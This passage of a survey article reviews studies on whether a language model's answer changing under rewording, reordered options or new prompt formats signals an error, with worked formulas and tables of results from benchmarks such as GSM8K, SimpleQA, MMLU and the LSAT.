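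The pattern reverses on SimpleQA, partly because the models get so few questions right (9 percent for GPT-3.5). When correct answers are this rare, a correct reply to one wording often differs from most of the replies to other wordings, so a majority vote discards it.

The grading adds to the effect because, on the factual sets, changing from one wrong answer to another leaves the grade the same. A model that always declines to answer also looks perfectly stable. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 96 percent of the SimpleQA questions. Only 6.5 percent of the questions it had not got right received more than one grade, compared with about six of the ten questions it had got right.

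A stricter test is whether any rewording changed an answer's grade. By this test, right answers were more stable than the others in all 13 models on GSM8K and in nine on TruthfulQA. The four exceptions on TruthfulQA were the least accurate models there, each with less than a third of the questions right. Right answers were also more stable in seven models on MATH-500, where the best models made fewer than ten errors each, but in only two on SimpleQA, where another model had no right answers to compare. The rates behind these counts don't match the overall rates in the paper's main results, so the direction of each comparison is more reliable than its size.

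### Counting different wrong answers separately

For the two mathematics sets, Faghih and colleagues report how often the answers to two randomly chosen wordings of a question differ in grade ($D_g$) and how often they differ in the number given ($D_v$). From these rates, one can calculate how often right and wrong answers change, including changes from one wrong number to another.

Let $p$ be the average accuracy over all wordings. Two answers with different grades consist of one right and one wrong answer, in either order, so the chance of drawing a right answer and then a wrong one is $D_g/2$. If the answer to one wording is right, the chance that another wording gives a different answer is therefore

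$$P(\text{differs} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{D_g}{2p}$$

Two answers with the same grade but different numbers must both be wrong, because each problem has only one correct result. Such pairs make up $D_v - D_g$ of the total. Adding the pairs in which a wrong answer meets a right one gives

$$P(\text{differs} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{D_v - D_g/2}{1-p}$$

For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, $p$ is 0.773, $D_g$ is 0.16 and $D_v$ is 0.24. With these values, a right answer changes 10 percent of the time and a wrong one 70 percent.

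| Questions | Model | Average accuracy | Right answers that change | Wrong answers that change | Share of changed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1 | 90% | 4% | 58% | 60% |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 77% | 10% | 70% | 67% |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 71% | 12% | 72% | 71% |
| GSM8K | Qwen 3 0.6B | 58% | 20% | 73% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | GPT-3.5 | 43% | 15% | 50% | 81% |
| MATH-500 | Llama 3 8B | 27% | 21% | 54% | 88% |

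If a reviewer asks each question in just one other wording and marks the answer as "changed" or "unchanged", the AUROC in these six cases is between 0.67 and 0.80, with half credit for ties. These results are approximate because the published inputs have only two decimals. GPT-4.1's 58 percent, for example, could be anywhere from about 51 to 66 percent.

Llama 3 8B got only 27 percent of the MATH-500 answers right, yet its wrong answers still changed more than twice as often as its right ones. Low accuracy didn't reverse the result here, so the reversal on SimpleQA may come largely from the grading. A count of distinct wrong names would show whether it does, but Faghih and colleagues don't report one.

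### How many errors come from the wording?

In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) used problems with only two possible answers, so any change of answer is from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In one problem, a man stands in front of a cashier at a grocery store, and the model must decide whether the sentence "The man got a discount" makes it more or less likely that he is smiling. Crowdworkers wrote 7,782 rewordings of 1,000 such problems. A rewording could add a small detail as long as the correct answer stayed the same, so "The man saved 10% with a coupon" would be acceptable.

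Their main measure, $P_C$, is the probability that a model gets two wordings of the same problem either both right or both wrong. Let $\theta$ be the model's accuracy on the wordings of one problem and $A$ its overall accuracy. The variance of its right and wrong marks is $A(1-A)$ in total, and the average variance within a problem is the part caused by wording:

$$\text{share due to wording} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}{A(1-A)} = \frac{1-P_C}{2A(1-A)}$$

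The share is zero if rewording a problem never changes whether the model gets it right. It is one if the model has the same accuracy on every problem, so that whether an answer is wrong depends only on the wording.

Srikanth and colleagues don't give a single share of errors, but their formula can be applied to the results for RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 that they trained for these tasks. Across four sets of problems, RoBERTa was 78 to 88 percent accurate and had a $P_C$ of 86 to 92 percent, so wording accounted for 37 to 45 percent of the variance. For DeBERTa, a related model, wording accounted for 43 to 58 percent.

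The share of errors that a new wording of the same problem would correct is a separate figure, equal to $(1-P_C)/2$ divided by the error rate. For RoBERTa it is between 29 and 37 percent. Dividing $(1-P_C)/2$ by the accuracy instead gives the share of right answers that would become wrong, which is only 5 to 8 percent.

Trying many rewordings detects more of the errors. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, at least one wording produced the right answer for 48 percent of the GSM8K problems that GPT-4.1 had originally got wrong. The figure was 45 percent for TruthfulQA and 20 percent for SimpleQA, where the remaining 80 percent also includes questions that the model declined to answer. No wording corrected the other 52 percent of the GSM8K errors, though some of those answers may have changed to different wrong numbers.

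Srikanth and colleagues also had two programs reword the same problems and found that RoBERTa was more consistent on the automatic rewordings than on the human ones in three of the four sets. The human rewordings differed more from the originals in vocabulary and sentence structure. A tester who relies on automatic rewordings may therefore miss flips that users would cause.

### False alarms on theorems that a model knows

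A change in answer under rewording is a less useful sign of error if right answers often change too. Thomas and Thomas measure this with the Conditional Inconsistency Rate. Of the theorems that a model judges correctly in the standard wording, it is the share that the model gets wrong in at least one rewording. Because the rate covers only answers that were right at first, it can't show whether wrong answers change more often.

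The 43 theorems that all nine models got right in the standard wording allow a comparison on equally difficult material. DeepSeek V3 flipped on two of them (4.7 percent) and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 18 (41.9 percent). A flip by Haiku is therefore much weaker evidence of an error in the original answer than a flip by DeepSeek, unless Haiku's wrong answers also flip more often. In an enlarged set of 103 theorems, all models got 84 right, and DeepSeek flipped on 9.5 percent of those and Haiku on 41.7 percent. This is only a partial replication because the enlarged set includes the original 50 theorems.

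Most of the flips were repeatable. Thomas and Thomas ran each question eight times at a temperature of 0.7. They called a flip systematic if the model answered the rewording correctly at most a quarter of the time, and stochastic if it did so between a quarter and three quarters. Haiku had systematic flips on 35.4 percent of the theorems it knew and flips of either kind on 37.5 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger Anthropic model, the rates were 10.6 and 12.8 percent. Random sampling therefore explains only about two points of each total. Most of the other models had rates similar to Sonnet's, and 50 theorems were too few to rank them.

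All the theorems in this test are true, so a model that always answered "true" would appear perfectly accurate and stable. To check for this bias, Thomas and Thomas wrote a false version of each of the 50 theorems, for example by dropping a condition or moving a boundary by one, and tested Sonnet and Haiku on both versions. Always answering "true" would give a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false statements) of 50 percent. Sonnet scored 93.2 percent and Haiku 89.3 percent.

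Both models were more consistent on the false statements. Haiku rejected 82 percent of them in every wording but accepted only 50 percent of the true ones in every wording. This rules out a general bias towards "true" in Haiku, but it may have the opposite bias. If Haiku answers "false" whenever an unfamiliar wording lowers its confidence, it will change its answers on true theorems and look reliable on false ones. The only check on models other than Sonnet and Haiku was an easier pilot with blatant negations, so a bias towards "true" could still explain part of DeepSeek V3's stability.

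Which model produces more false alarms also depends on the kind of rewording. When a rewording reversed a comparison, such as changing $\sqrt{x} \ge 0$ to $0 \le \sqrt{x}$, Sonnet failed 16.7 percent of the questions and GPT-4o failed none. When a rewording replaced a term with its definition, such as "prime" with "has exactly two positive divisors", GPT-4o failed 10 percent and Sonnet 6 to 8 percent.

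### Could faulty rewordings cause the flips?

A model should change its answer if the rewording changes the question. Thomas and Thomas found such rewordings in their own test, where GPT-4o had varied logical connectives, for example by replacing "if and only if" with "exactly when". They audited 15 of these rewordings and found that seven (47 percent) wrongly turned a one-way statement into a two-way one. One of the theorems says that if a number divides two others, it also divides their sum. The reverse is false, since 2 divides 3 + 5 but neither 3 nor 5. A model that answers "false" to the two-way version is right, but the test would count its answer as a flip. Without the seven faulty rewordings, the failure rate on connective changes fell from 22 to about 11 percent.

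To find such mistakes inexpensively, Thomas and Thomas propose flagging a rewording if at least six of the nine models fail it after passing the standard wording. This rule found all seven faulty connective rewordings. With four models and a threshold of three, it also flagged 4 of the 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, a published test of mathematical reasoning. Removing those groups moved GPT-4o from second place to last among the four models, because its answers had matched the faulty labels.

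The rule can't distinguish a valid rewording that misleads most models from a faulty one, so removing rewordings automatically could hide errors that the models share. It can also miss a faulty rewording if the new statement happens to have the same truth value as the original. In a separate trial, the rule caught all eight faulty rewordings that reversed the truth value but missed the one that didn't.

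Faghih and colleagues had five annotators judge about 1,250 pairs of questions to check the rewordings. The annotators agreed with the automatic checks on 92.4 percent of pairs for GSM8K, 94.6 percent for MATH-500, 96.9 percent for SimpleQA and 98.0 percent for TruthfulQA. So faulty rewordings were far less common than among the connective changes in *FormInv*, and they can't explain most of the instability.

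However, even a low rate of mistakes adds up over many rewordings. If 7.6 percent of the GSM8K rewordings were faulty and the mistakes fell independently, the chance that a question with 8.4 rewordings had at least one would be

$$1 - 0.924^{8.4} \approx 0.49$$

Faulty rewordings affect any measure that counts a question as unstable after a single conflicting answer. They affect a majority vote much less, because one faulty rewording among eight rarely changes the result.

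Faghih and colleagues then kept only the rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted, which raised agreement with the annotators on GSM8K to about 97.7 percent. The share of questions on which the original answer differed from the majority fell only slightly for Llama 3 8B, from 13.7 to 13.1 percent, but it fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Faulty rewordings may therefore have caused a third to a half of these differences in the two GPT-4.1 models, although the stricter check may also have removed some valid rewordings.

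### Predicting errors without an answer key

A few studies directly test whether inconsistent answers to paraphrased questions predict errors. In *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023) built a set of factual questions with high-quality paraphrases and used five models' answers to predict which would be correct. Their predictions were significantly better than the baselines. They combined consistency across paraphrases with other measures that earlier work had linked to accuracy, so the result supports using consistency as part of a predictor, but not necessarily on its own.

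Cox and colleagues isolated the effect of wording better because they kept the number of answers constant. The gain from using several wordings was slightly smaller on Natural Questions, a harder set based on real searches, than on trivia questions. With twelve GPT-3.5 answers per question, the AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.692 with one wording to 0.720 with six.

The method of comparing answers made a larger difference there. Cox and colleagues measured how widely the answers spread in meaning. When they instead calculated entropy over the exact text of the answers, the AUROC on Natural Questions was about 0.54, barely above chance, whether they used one wording or six. Exact comparison treats "USA" and "The United States" as a disagreement, which adds false alarms.

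They also tried adding irrelevant tokens to the question and changing the system message, which gives the model general instructions. Paraphrasing improved the AUROC the most, without lowering accuracy. Raising the temperature could also improve the AUROC, but it lowered accuracy.

In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption behind all such scores, that a model's right answers resemble its other answers more than its wrong answers do. They collected 30 answers to each prompt without rewording it, five at each of six temperatures, and scored each answer by its average word overlap with the others. The assumption held on average in all eight data sets, which covered question answering, summaries and database queries. Wrong answers also resembled one another less than right answers did.

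The AUROC was 0.85 on questions about a given text, 0.80 on trivia questions and 0.76 on database queries. The average probability of the answer's tokens, which requires access to the model's internal numbers, gave 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62. On the two question sets, however, Xiao and colleagues also used word overlap with a reference answer to decide which answers were right. Answers that share many words with the same reference tend to share words with one another, so the method may account for part of the result. The AUROC was lowest on database queries, where they avoided this problem by running each query and comparing its output with the correct output.

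In their database experiments, Xiao and colleagues also tested a model that had been trained further on the task. On two of the three data sets, the difference between right and wrong answers was smaller for this model than for one that only saw examples in the prompt. They suggest that the trained model's wrong answers may have become less varied. If so, training a model on a task can make variation a weaker sign of error even when it improves accuracy.

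### When the model rewords the question itself

Faghih and colleagues also tested whether rewordings could improve answers. They asked each model to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question and then give one answer with the paraphrases still in its context. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models, and they concluded that the method partly recovers knowledge the models already had.

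| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% | 9% → 10% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |

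GPT-3.5 mainly changed by declining far fewer questions. Its share of correct answers rose by 3.1 points and its share of incorrect answers by 28.7 points, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell. Qwen 3 8B changed in much the same way. GPT-4o answered less often and made fewer errors. Only GPT-4.1 gave more correct answers with almost no increase in incorrect ones, and its gain was small.

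The method also produces a single final answer, so users can't see whether different wordings would have led to different answers. For GPT-3.5, the method would replace many honest refusals with wrong answers and hide the disagreement that could have warned users about them.

### Larger models and models that reason

Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen 3 model, each with and without a long written chain of reasoning before the answer. Averaged over all four question sets, larger models and models that reasoned had fewer mismatches between the original answer and the majority answer. This pattern was less consistent within individual sets. Each cell shows the mismatch rate in percent, first without reasoning and then with it.

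| Size (parameters) | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 17.7 → 12.5 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 9.1 → 28.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 11.4 → 7.2 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 21.8 → 13.7 |
| 4 billion | 5.7 → 3.8 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 20.3 → 18.8 |
| 8 billion | 4.8 → 2.8 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 16.3 → 20.2 |
| 14 billion | 3.3 → 3.1 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 16.3 → 19.2 |
| 32 billion | 4.1 → 3.1 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 15.0 → 20.5 |

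Reasoning reduced mismatches at every size on GSM8K and TruthfulQA, where it also made the models more accurate. On SimpleQA, it increased mismatches at four of the six sizes. A model can't work out an obscure date or name by reasoning, and the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on SimpleQA was about 4 percent with or without it. Mismatches jumped for the smallest model because reasoning cut the share of questions it declined from 90 percent to 38 percent, so it gave many more answers that could change.

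Thomas and Thomas likewise found no consistent benefit from reasoning after allowing for accuracy. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, flipped on 18.4 percent of the theorems it knew, while DeepSeek V3 had systematic flips on 4.0 percent. But on a separate set of 100 harder theorems, the two reasoning models were the most stable of the nine tested.

Pretraining and later training can have opposite effects on consistency. Srikanth and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa pretrained on between 1 million and about 30 billion tokens of general text, and both accuracy and consistency rose with more pretraining. When they trained a model on more examples of the reasoning task, accuracy rose but consistency fell. The models trained on the fewest examples were highly consistent only because they gave the same answer to every problem.

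The newest model in these comparisons is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and considerably stronger models have appeared since. If stability continues to improve with accuracy, those models will change their answers less often on questions like these, but the answers that do change won't necessarily be more likely to be wrong. On GSM8K, 73 percent of Qwen 3 0.6B's changed answers were wrong, compared with 60 percent for the much more accurate GPT-4.1.

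## Do changes under reordered options or new formats signal errors as well?

Answers that change when a tester reorders the options are wrong more often than answers that stay the same, but there is less evidence for this than for rewording, and it is harder to interpret. A model may change its answer because it is unsure, because it favours a certain letter or place in the list, or both. After a format change, an answer may only appear to have changed because the grading program failed to recognise it.

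### When an answer follows its letter

Suppose a question has two options, X and Y, labelled A and B. Judging by content alone, the model finds Y twice as likely as X. It also favours the letter A over B by three to one, whatever the letters stand for, and the two preferences multiply. If X comes first, the odds of A against B are

$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5$$

and the model answers A, which is X. If Y comes first, the odds are $3 \times 2 = 6$ and it answers A again, which is now Y. The answer has flipped. If the model had found Y five times as likely as X, it would have chosen Y in both orders.

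If a model's answer changes when the options are reordered, its preference between the options is weaker than its preference between the letters. When the letter preference is slight, only near-ties flip, so a flip indicates a small margin, as it does after a rewording. A model with a strong letter preference also flips on questions where it clearly favours one option.

The extreme case is a model that has no knowledge and always answers A. A tester asks it "Which metal is liquid at room temperature?" four times, rotating the answer options each time.

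| A | B | C | D | Letter chosen | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tin | zinc | mercury | lead | A | tin |
| lead | tin | zinc | mercury | A | lead |
| mercury | lead | tin | zinc | A | mercury |
| zinc | mercury | lead | tin | A | zinc |

When options are reordered, a tester has to compare the contents of the chosen options rather than their letters. If the tester compared letters, a model that always answers A would look stable across the four orders. A model that knows the answer would choose mercury every time, but its letters would be C, D, A and B, so the tester would count four different answers. When contents are compared, the model that always answers A flips on every question and the model that knows the answer never does.

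Real models have come close to this extreme. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its place in the list. One test swapped the letters while the options stayed in place, and another moved each option together with its letter. On Winogrande, a set of sentence puzzles with two options, Llama 2 7B changed its choice on 4 percent of questions when the letters were swapped and on 97 percent when the options moved, so it was choosing by place. Llama 2 13B changed its choice on 89 percent when the letters were swapped and on 4 percent when the options moved, so it was choosing by letter. Both models got fewer than half of the puzzles right. Three stronger models (PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5) were more sensitive to order than to letters in 17 of 18 comparisons.

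The number of flips alone can't distinguish a fixed preference for A from guesswork. A model that guessed at random in each of the four rotations would change its option on 98 percent of questions. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, therefore also measure where the changing answers fall. They ask each question in every rotation, keep only the questions that flip, and calculate the share of answers on each letter. The standard deviation of these shares is the positional skew. It is 0.43 for a model that always picks A out of four options, and close to zero for one that guesses at random. The same standard deviation over all questions, including the stable ones, is a common score for letter bias, and it equals

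$$\text{bias score} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

because a stable answer lands once on every letter and can't make the shares uneven. Two models can thus have the same bias score although one flips often with a slight lean towards A and the other flips rarely with a strong one.

### Best and worst orderings

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested GPT-4 and the older InstructGPT on five tasks. They measured the gap in each model's accuracy between the most and least favourable orderings of the options. GPT-4's gap was 13.1 points on logical deduction, where it normally scored 92.3 percent, and 53 points on abstract algebra. InstructGPT's gaps ranged from 43 to 74 points.

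They used the answer key to choose these orderings, so the gaps are much larger than a user would see after shuffling the options at random. If they chose the orderings separately for each question, as their description suggests, the gap is the reliability gap described earlier, with orderings in place of rewordings. A model that always answers A would then have a gap of 100 points.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also report a strong correlation between the gap and the error rate, but each data point is a whole task. The correlation shows that models are more sensitive on tasks where they make more errors, but it doesn't show that a flip on a given question signals a wrong answer. Their published scores allow a rough comparison of right and wrong answers, again assuming they chose the orderings separately for each question. The table gives the results for GPT-4.

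| Task | Accuracy in original order | Gap (points) | Right answers that some ordering made wrong | Wrong answers that some ordering made right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 92.3% | 13.1 | 9% | 65% |
| CommonsenseQA | 84.3% | 22.9 | 15% | 66% |
| High school chemistry | 71.9% | 41.8 | 33% | 65% |
| Professional law | 66.1% | 24.8 | 19% | 36% |
| Abstract algebra | 57.0% | 53.0 | 53% | 53% |

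On four of the tasks, wrong answers became right more often than right answers became wrong. On abstract algebra, however, InstructGPT got only 33 percent of the questions right, and some ordering overturned 94 percent of those right answers but corrected only 58 percent of the wrong ones. These figures leave out changes from one wrong option to another, so they understate how often wrong answers changed.

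Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjecture that reordering the options changes a model's answer only when the model is uncertain between the top options and has a positional bias that decides between them. One of their examples asks what most items in retail stores are "even when they are on sale", and both models' answers went back and forth between "overpriced" and "expensive". When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models said yes for over 94 percent of the sensitive questions. That would be stronger evidence of uncertainty if the paper also gave the rate for questions whose answers didn't change.

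### Removing a letter preference

PriDe, short for debiasing with prior estimation, is a method for removing a model's preference for certain letters without an answer key. As *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) explains, it treats the probability of each letter as the product of a prior for that letter and a preference for the option that the letter stands for:

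$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \;\propto\; P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{option})$$

PriDe runs the model on every rotation of a question's options and averages the logarithm of each letter's probability. Each option appears once at every letter, so the options contribute equally to every average, and any difference between the letters' averages comes from the prior. In the example with X and Y, the odds of A were 1.5 in one order and 6 in the other. Averaging their logarithms and exponentiating gives $\sqrt{1.5 \times 6} = 3$, which is the letter preference assumed at the start. Dividing both odds by 3 leaves 0.5 and 2, so the corrected answer is Y in both orders.

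Asking every question in every rotation would take many model calls, so PriDe estimates the prior on a small sample of questions and applies the average to the rest, which the model answers only once. The method requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services hide.

The original paper, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), gives evidence that the option letter affects the answer most when the model is unsure. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the chat version of Llama 2 70B gave its chosen letter an average probability of 0.81. On the questions where PriDe changed the answer, the average was 0.50 before the change.

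If a shared letter preference caused most flips, PriDe should remove most of them. Ok and colleagues tested this on 41 open models and 12 sets of questions. For questions with at least three options, accuracy varied by 16.7 points depending on which letter held the correct answer, and PriDe reduced this to 9.6 points. The flip rate hardly changed. A letter preference shared across questions therefore affects which letter the model switches to more than whether it switches. The remaining flips could come from preferences that differ between questions, errors in the estimated prior or something else. Ok and colleagues don't separate these causes, so a tester can't rely on PriDe to remove the flips caused by positional bias and leave only those caused by uncertainty.

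They also tested a method that asks each question with the options in a given order and in reverse, multiplies each option's two probabilities, and chooses the option with the largest product. This removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. In nine out of ten of these new stable errors, the wrong option had already been the model's most frequent choice. Before the correction, the answers to these questions flipped, which would have alerted a reviewer.

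### Are the answers that flip wrong?

Across pairs of a model and a question set, Ok and colleagues found a correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. Part of this is arithmetic. With $K$ options and $K$ rotations, each question that flips must produce at least one wrong answer, so

$$\text{flip rate} \le K(1-A)$$

where $A$ is the accuracy over all rotations. A model that is 95 percent accurate on four-option questions can flip on at most 20 percent of them. The correlation remained in cases where this limit had no effect.

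They also found that the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options separated questions whose answers flipped from those whose answers didn't, with a median AUROC of 0.85. This held even among questions that the model got wrong in every rotation. The result links flips to uncertainty, as the margin argument predicts, but it doesn't measure how well flips separate wrong answers from right ones.

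The most direct evidence on reordered options comes from a test of Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that scores each answer option instead of writing text. *Maya a1* (Khan and L, 2026) tested it on 951 questions, using every rotation of the options for questions with three or five options and six random orders for questions with twelve. Laya changed its answer on 25.8 percent of the questions. It was 41.6 percent accurate on those questions and 78.6 percent accurate on the rest.

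These figures imply that about 49 percent of the wrong answers flipped, compared with 16 percent of the right ones. Using flips to detect errors therefore gives an AUROC of about 0.67, with half credit for ties, and misses about half of the errors. Laya's confidence also predicted well which answers would change. Laya flipped on 54 percent of the questions in the least confident third and 8 percent in the most confident third.

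Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the questions and their labels, so a "right" answer is one that agrees with Qwen. Khan and L kept only the questions on which two separate calls to Qwen agreed. Some questions used texts in twelve languages other than English, and on these Laya did little better than chance and flipped 36.4 percent of the time. Some of the contrast between flipping and stable questions may therefore come from differences between languages. A flip would still be a useful warning, but a reviewer could get some of the same benefit by checking the non-English questions first.

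*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models were about 44 percent accurate on questions where the majority answer changed with the order of the options. When a model gave the same wrong answer in every order, its confidence stayed high.

If a model is equally accurate under two orderings of the options, at least half of the original answers that change must be wrong. When the model chooses different options under the two orderings, at most one can be right, and equal overall accuracy means that right answers are equally common in each ordering among the questions where the answer changes. This holds however strong the positional bias is. For the model that always answers A, three quarters of the changed answers are wrong on average, but so are three quarters of all its answers, so knowing which answers change doesn't help identify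 the wrong ones.

### Reasoning models on a law school test

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and then shuffled each question's five options. Total accuracy changed by less than one point in every model. Ku also counted the answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and the last two columns of the table are calculated from those counts. An earlier paper on medical questions, *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation* (2025), also found changes of less than one point for DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 7B, but reported only totals.

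| Model | Accuracy, original → shuffled | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% → 98.7% | 3 | 2 | 0.3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% → 97.4% | 14 | 11 | 1.4% | 46% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% → 93.2% | 32 | 32 | 3.3% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% → 57.5% | 150 | 158 | 26% | 35% |

When the options were shuffled, the small distilled model, which learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, changed from right to wrong or back on 308 questions, although its total score barely moved. Half of QwQ-32B's changes started from a wrong answer, though only about 7 percent of all its answers were wrong. GPT-5 changed between right and wrong on only five questions. Most of its 12 errors stayed wrong after shuffling, so comparing its answers would have exposed them only if the model switched to another wrong option,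 which Ku didn't count.

Random sampling may account for many of these flips. When Ku asked each question five times without shuffling the options, the distilled 7B model gave the same answer every time on only 35 percent of the questions, compared with 93 percent for GPT-5. The small models lost and gained nearly equal numbers of correct answers, which Ku takes as a sign that their flips were random rather than caused by position. But these numbers must be nearly equal whenever total accuracy stays the same, so they can't rule out biases that favour different positions on different questions. No model chose any letter significantly more often than the others, which is stronger evidence against a general bias.

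Ku also tried three prompts: a plain question, a detailed set of instructions for an LSAT expert, and a request for only the letter of the answer. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 98.6 and 98.8 percent, and even the distilled 7B model's stayed between 56.6 and 57.9 percent. Ku does not report how many individual answers changed between prompts.

### New formats and the programs that grade them

Sclar and colleagues found differences of up to 76 points between formats. Using their method, FormatSpread, they also found that how well a format worked for one model was only weakly related to how well it worked for another. A poor result may therefore mean that the format doesn't suit the model rather than that the question is hard.

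Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from the grading. Many tests use scoring programs that don't evaluate a model's full reply. Some look for the answer in a fixed form and miss correct answers in any other form, while others compare the probabilities the model gives to the listed options.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 templates that varied the instructions, the answer labels and the requested form of reply. They graded the replies with conventional programs and with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question and the correct answer and judged whether each reply matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25 and 90 percent under conventional grading, depending on the template. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.28 under conventional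 grading and about 0.005 with Gemini as the judge. The ranking of four open models was also more consistent across templates with Gemini as the judge, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics questions, where the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions, the two kinds of grading gave similar results.

These figures describe total accuracy, and many individual answers still changed. For each question set, Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Overall, the models got 27 percent of the questions right under some templates and wrong under others. The share was 14 percent for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, where the standard deviation was only half a point, and 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Better grading removed most of the variation in total accuracy,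 but some answers still switched between right and wrong for reasons other than grading errors, and these switches were more common on some of the harder sets.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a grading error of the same kind in their own tests. When they asked five small models to reason step by step before answering ARC-Challenge questions, average accuracy appeared to fall from 80 to 14 percent. Their program accepted an answer only if the reply or its last line began with the correct letter, but the models often gave the letter in the middle of a sentence. When they searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is", accuracy rose to 76 percent. The program had therefore rejected about 1,500 of the 2,500 replies even though they were correct, and a tester could have mistaken many of them for flips.

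### Are the judges stable?

A model that grades replies may itself be sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges, or language models that evaluate texts, on 880 items in *JudgeSense*, which they present partly as a response to Hua and colleagues. Each judge received every item with two versions of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The researchers ran each version twice so they could subtract the changes that occurred without any rewording.

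Rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five. The loss was 5.7 points when they checked facts, 4.5 when they chose the response that people preferred, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, only the losses for coherence and fact-checking were clearly larger than two points, the threshold for a meaningful effect. Much of the coherence loss came from the five-point scale, since it fell to 7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to "high" and "low".

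This doesn't overturn the result in *Flaw or Artifact?*. The four tasks don't include comparing a reply with a known correct answer, which is probably easier than checking a fact without one. Hua and colleagues also used the same judging instructions for all 12 templates, and Gemma 2's results hardly changed when GPT-4o-mini replaced Gemini as the judge. But a judge can add its own flips if a tester changes its instructions between runs, and a stable judge isn't necessarily accurate. In an earlier version of JudgeSense, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew, the correct candidate always came first in the comparisons, so a judge that always answered A would have looked perfect.

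### When one format is much worse

Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that the position of the instructions can greatly affect accuracy. They had the five small models classify news by topic (AG News) and film reviews by sentiment (SST-2). Moving the instructions away from the text to be classified lowered accuracy for every model on both tasks, by 6 to 47 percentage points. The largest drop was for Llama 3.2 3B on news topics, from 75 to 28 percent. On two sets of reasoning questions, the same change moved accuracy by at most about six points in either direction. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models may treat a short text without adjacent instructions as text to continue rather than classify, but they didn't test this explanation.

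Such a drop can make changed answers a misleading sign of error. Llama 3.2 3B must have gone from right to wrong on at least 47 percent of the news texts, while only 25 percent of its answers were wrong in the better format. Even if all of those wrong answers had also changed, about 65 percent of the changed answers would have been right in that format. The minimum of one half doesn't apply here because the two formats aren't equally accurate. A tester without an answer key may not know which format is better and could discard mostly correct answers.

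Among ten models with one to eight billion parameters, Karmakar and Chatterjee found no significant correlation between size and the spread in accuracy across prompts. On film reviews, the spread was 8 points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 50 points for Mistral 7B. These are all small models, however. GPT-5 was stable across Ku's three prompts, which suggests that much stronger models are less sensitive to such changes, at least on long questions with clear instructions.

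### Comparison with rewording

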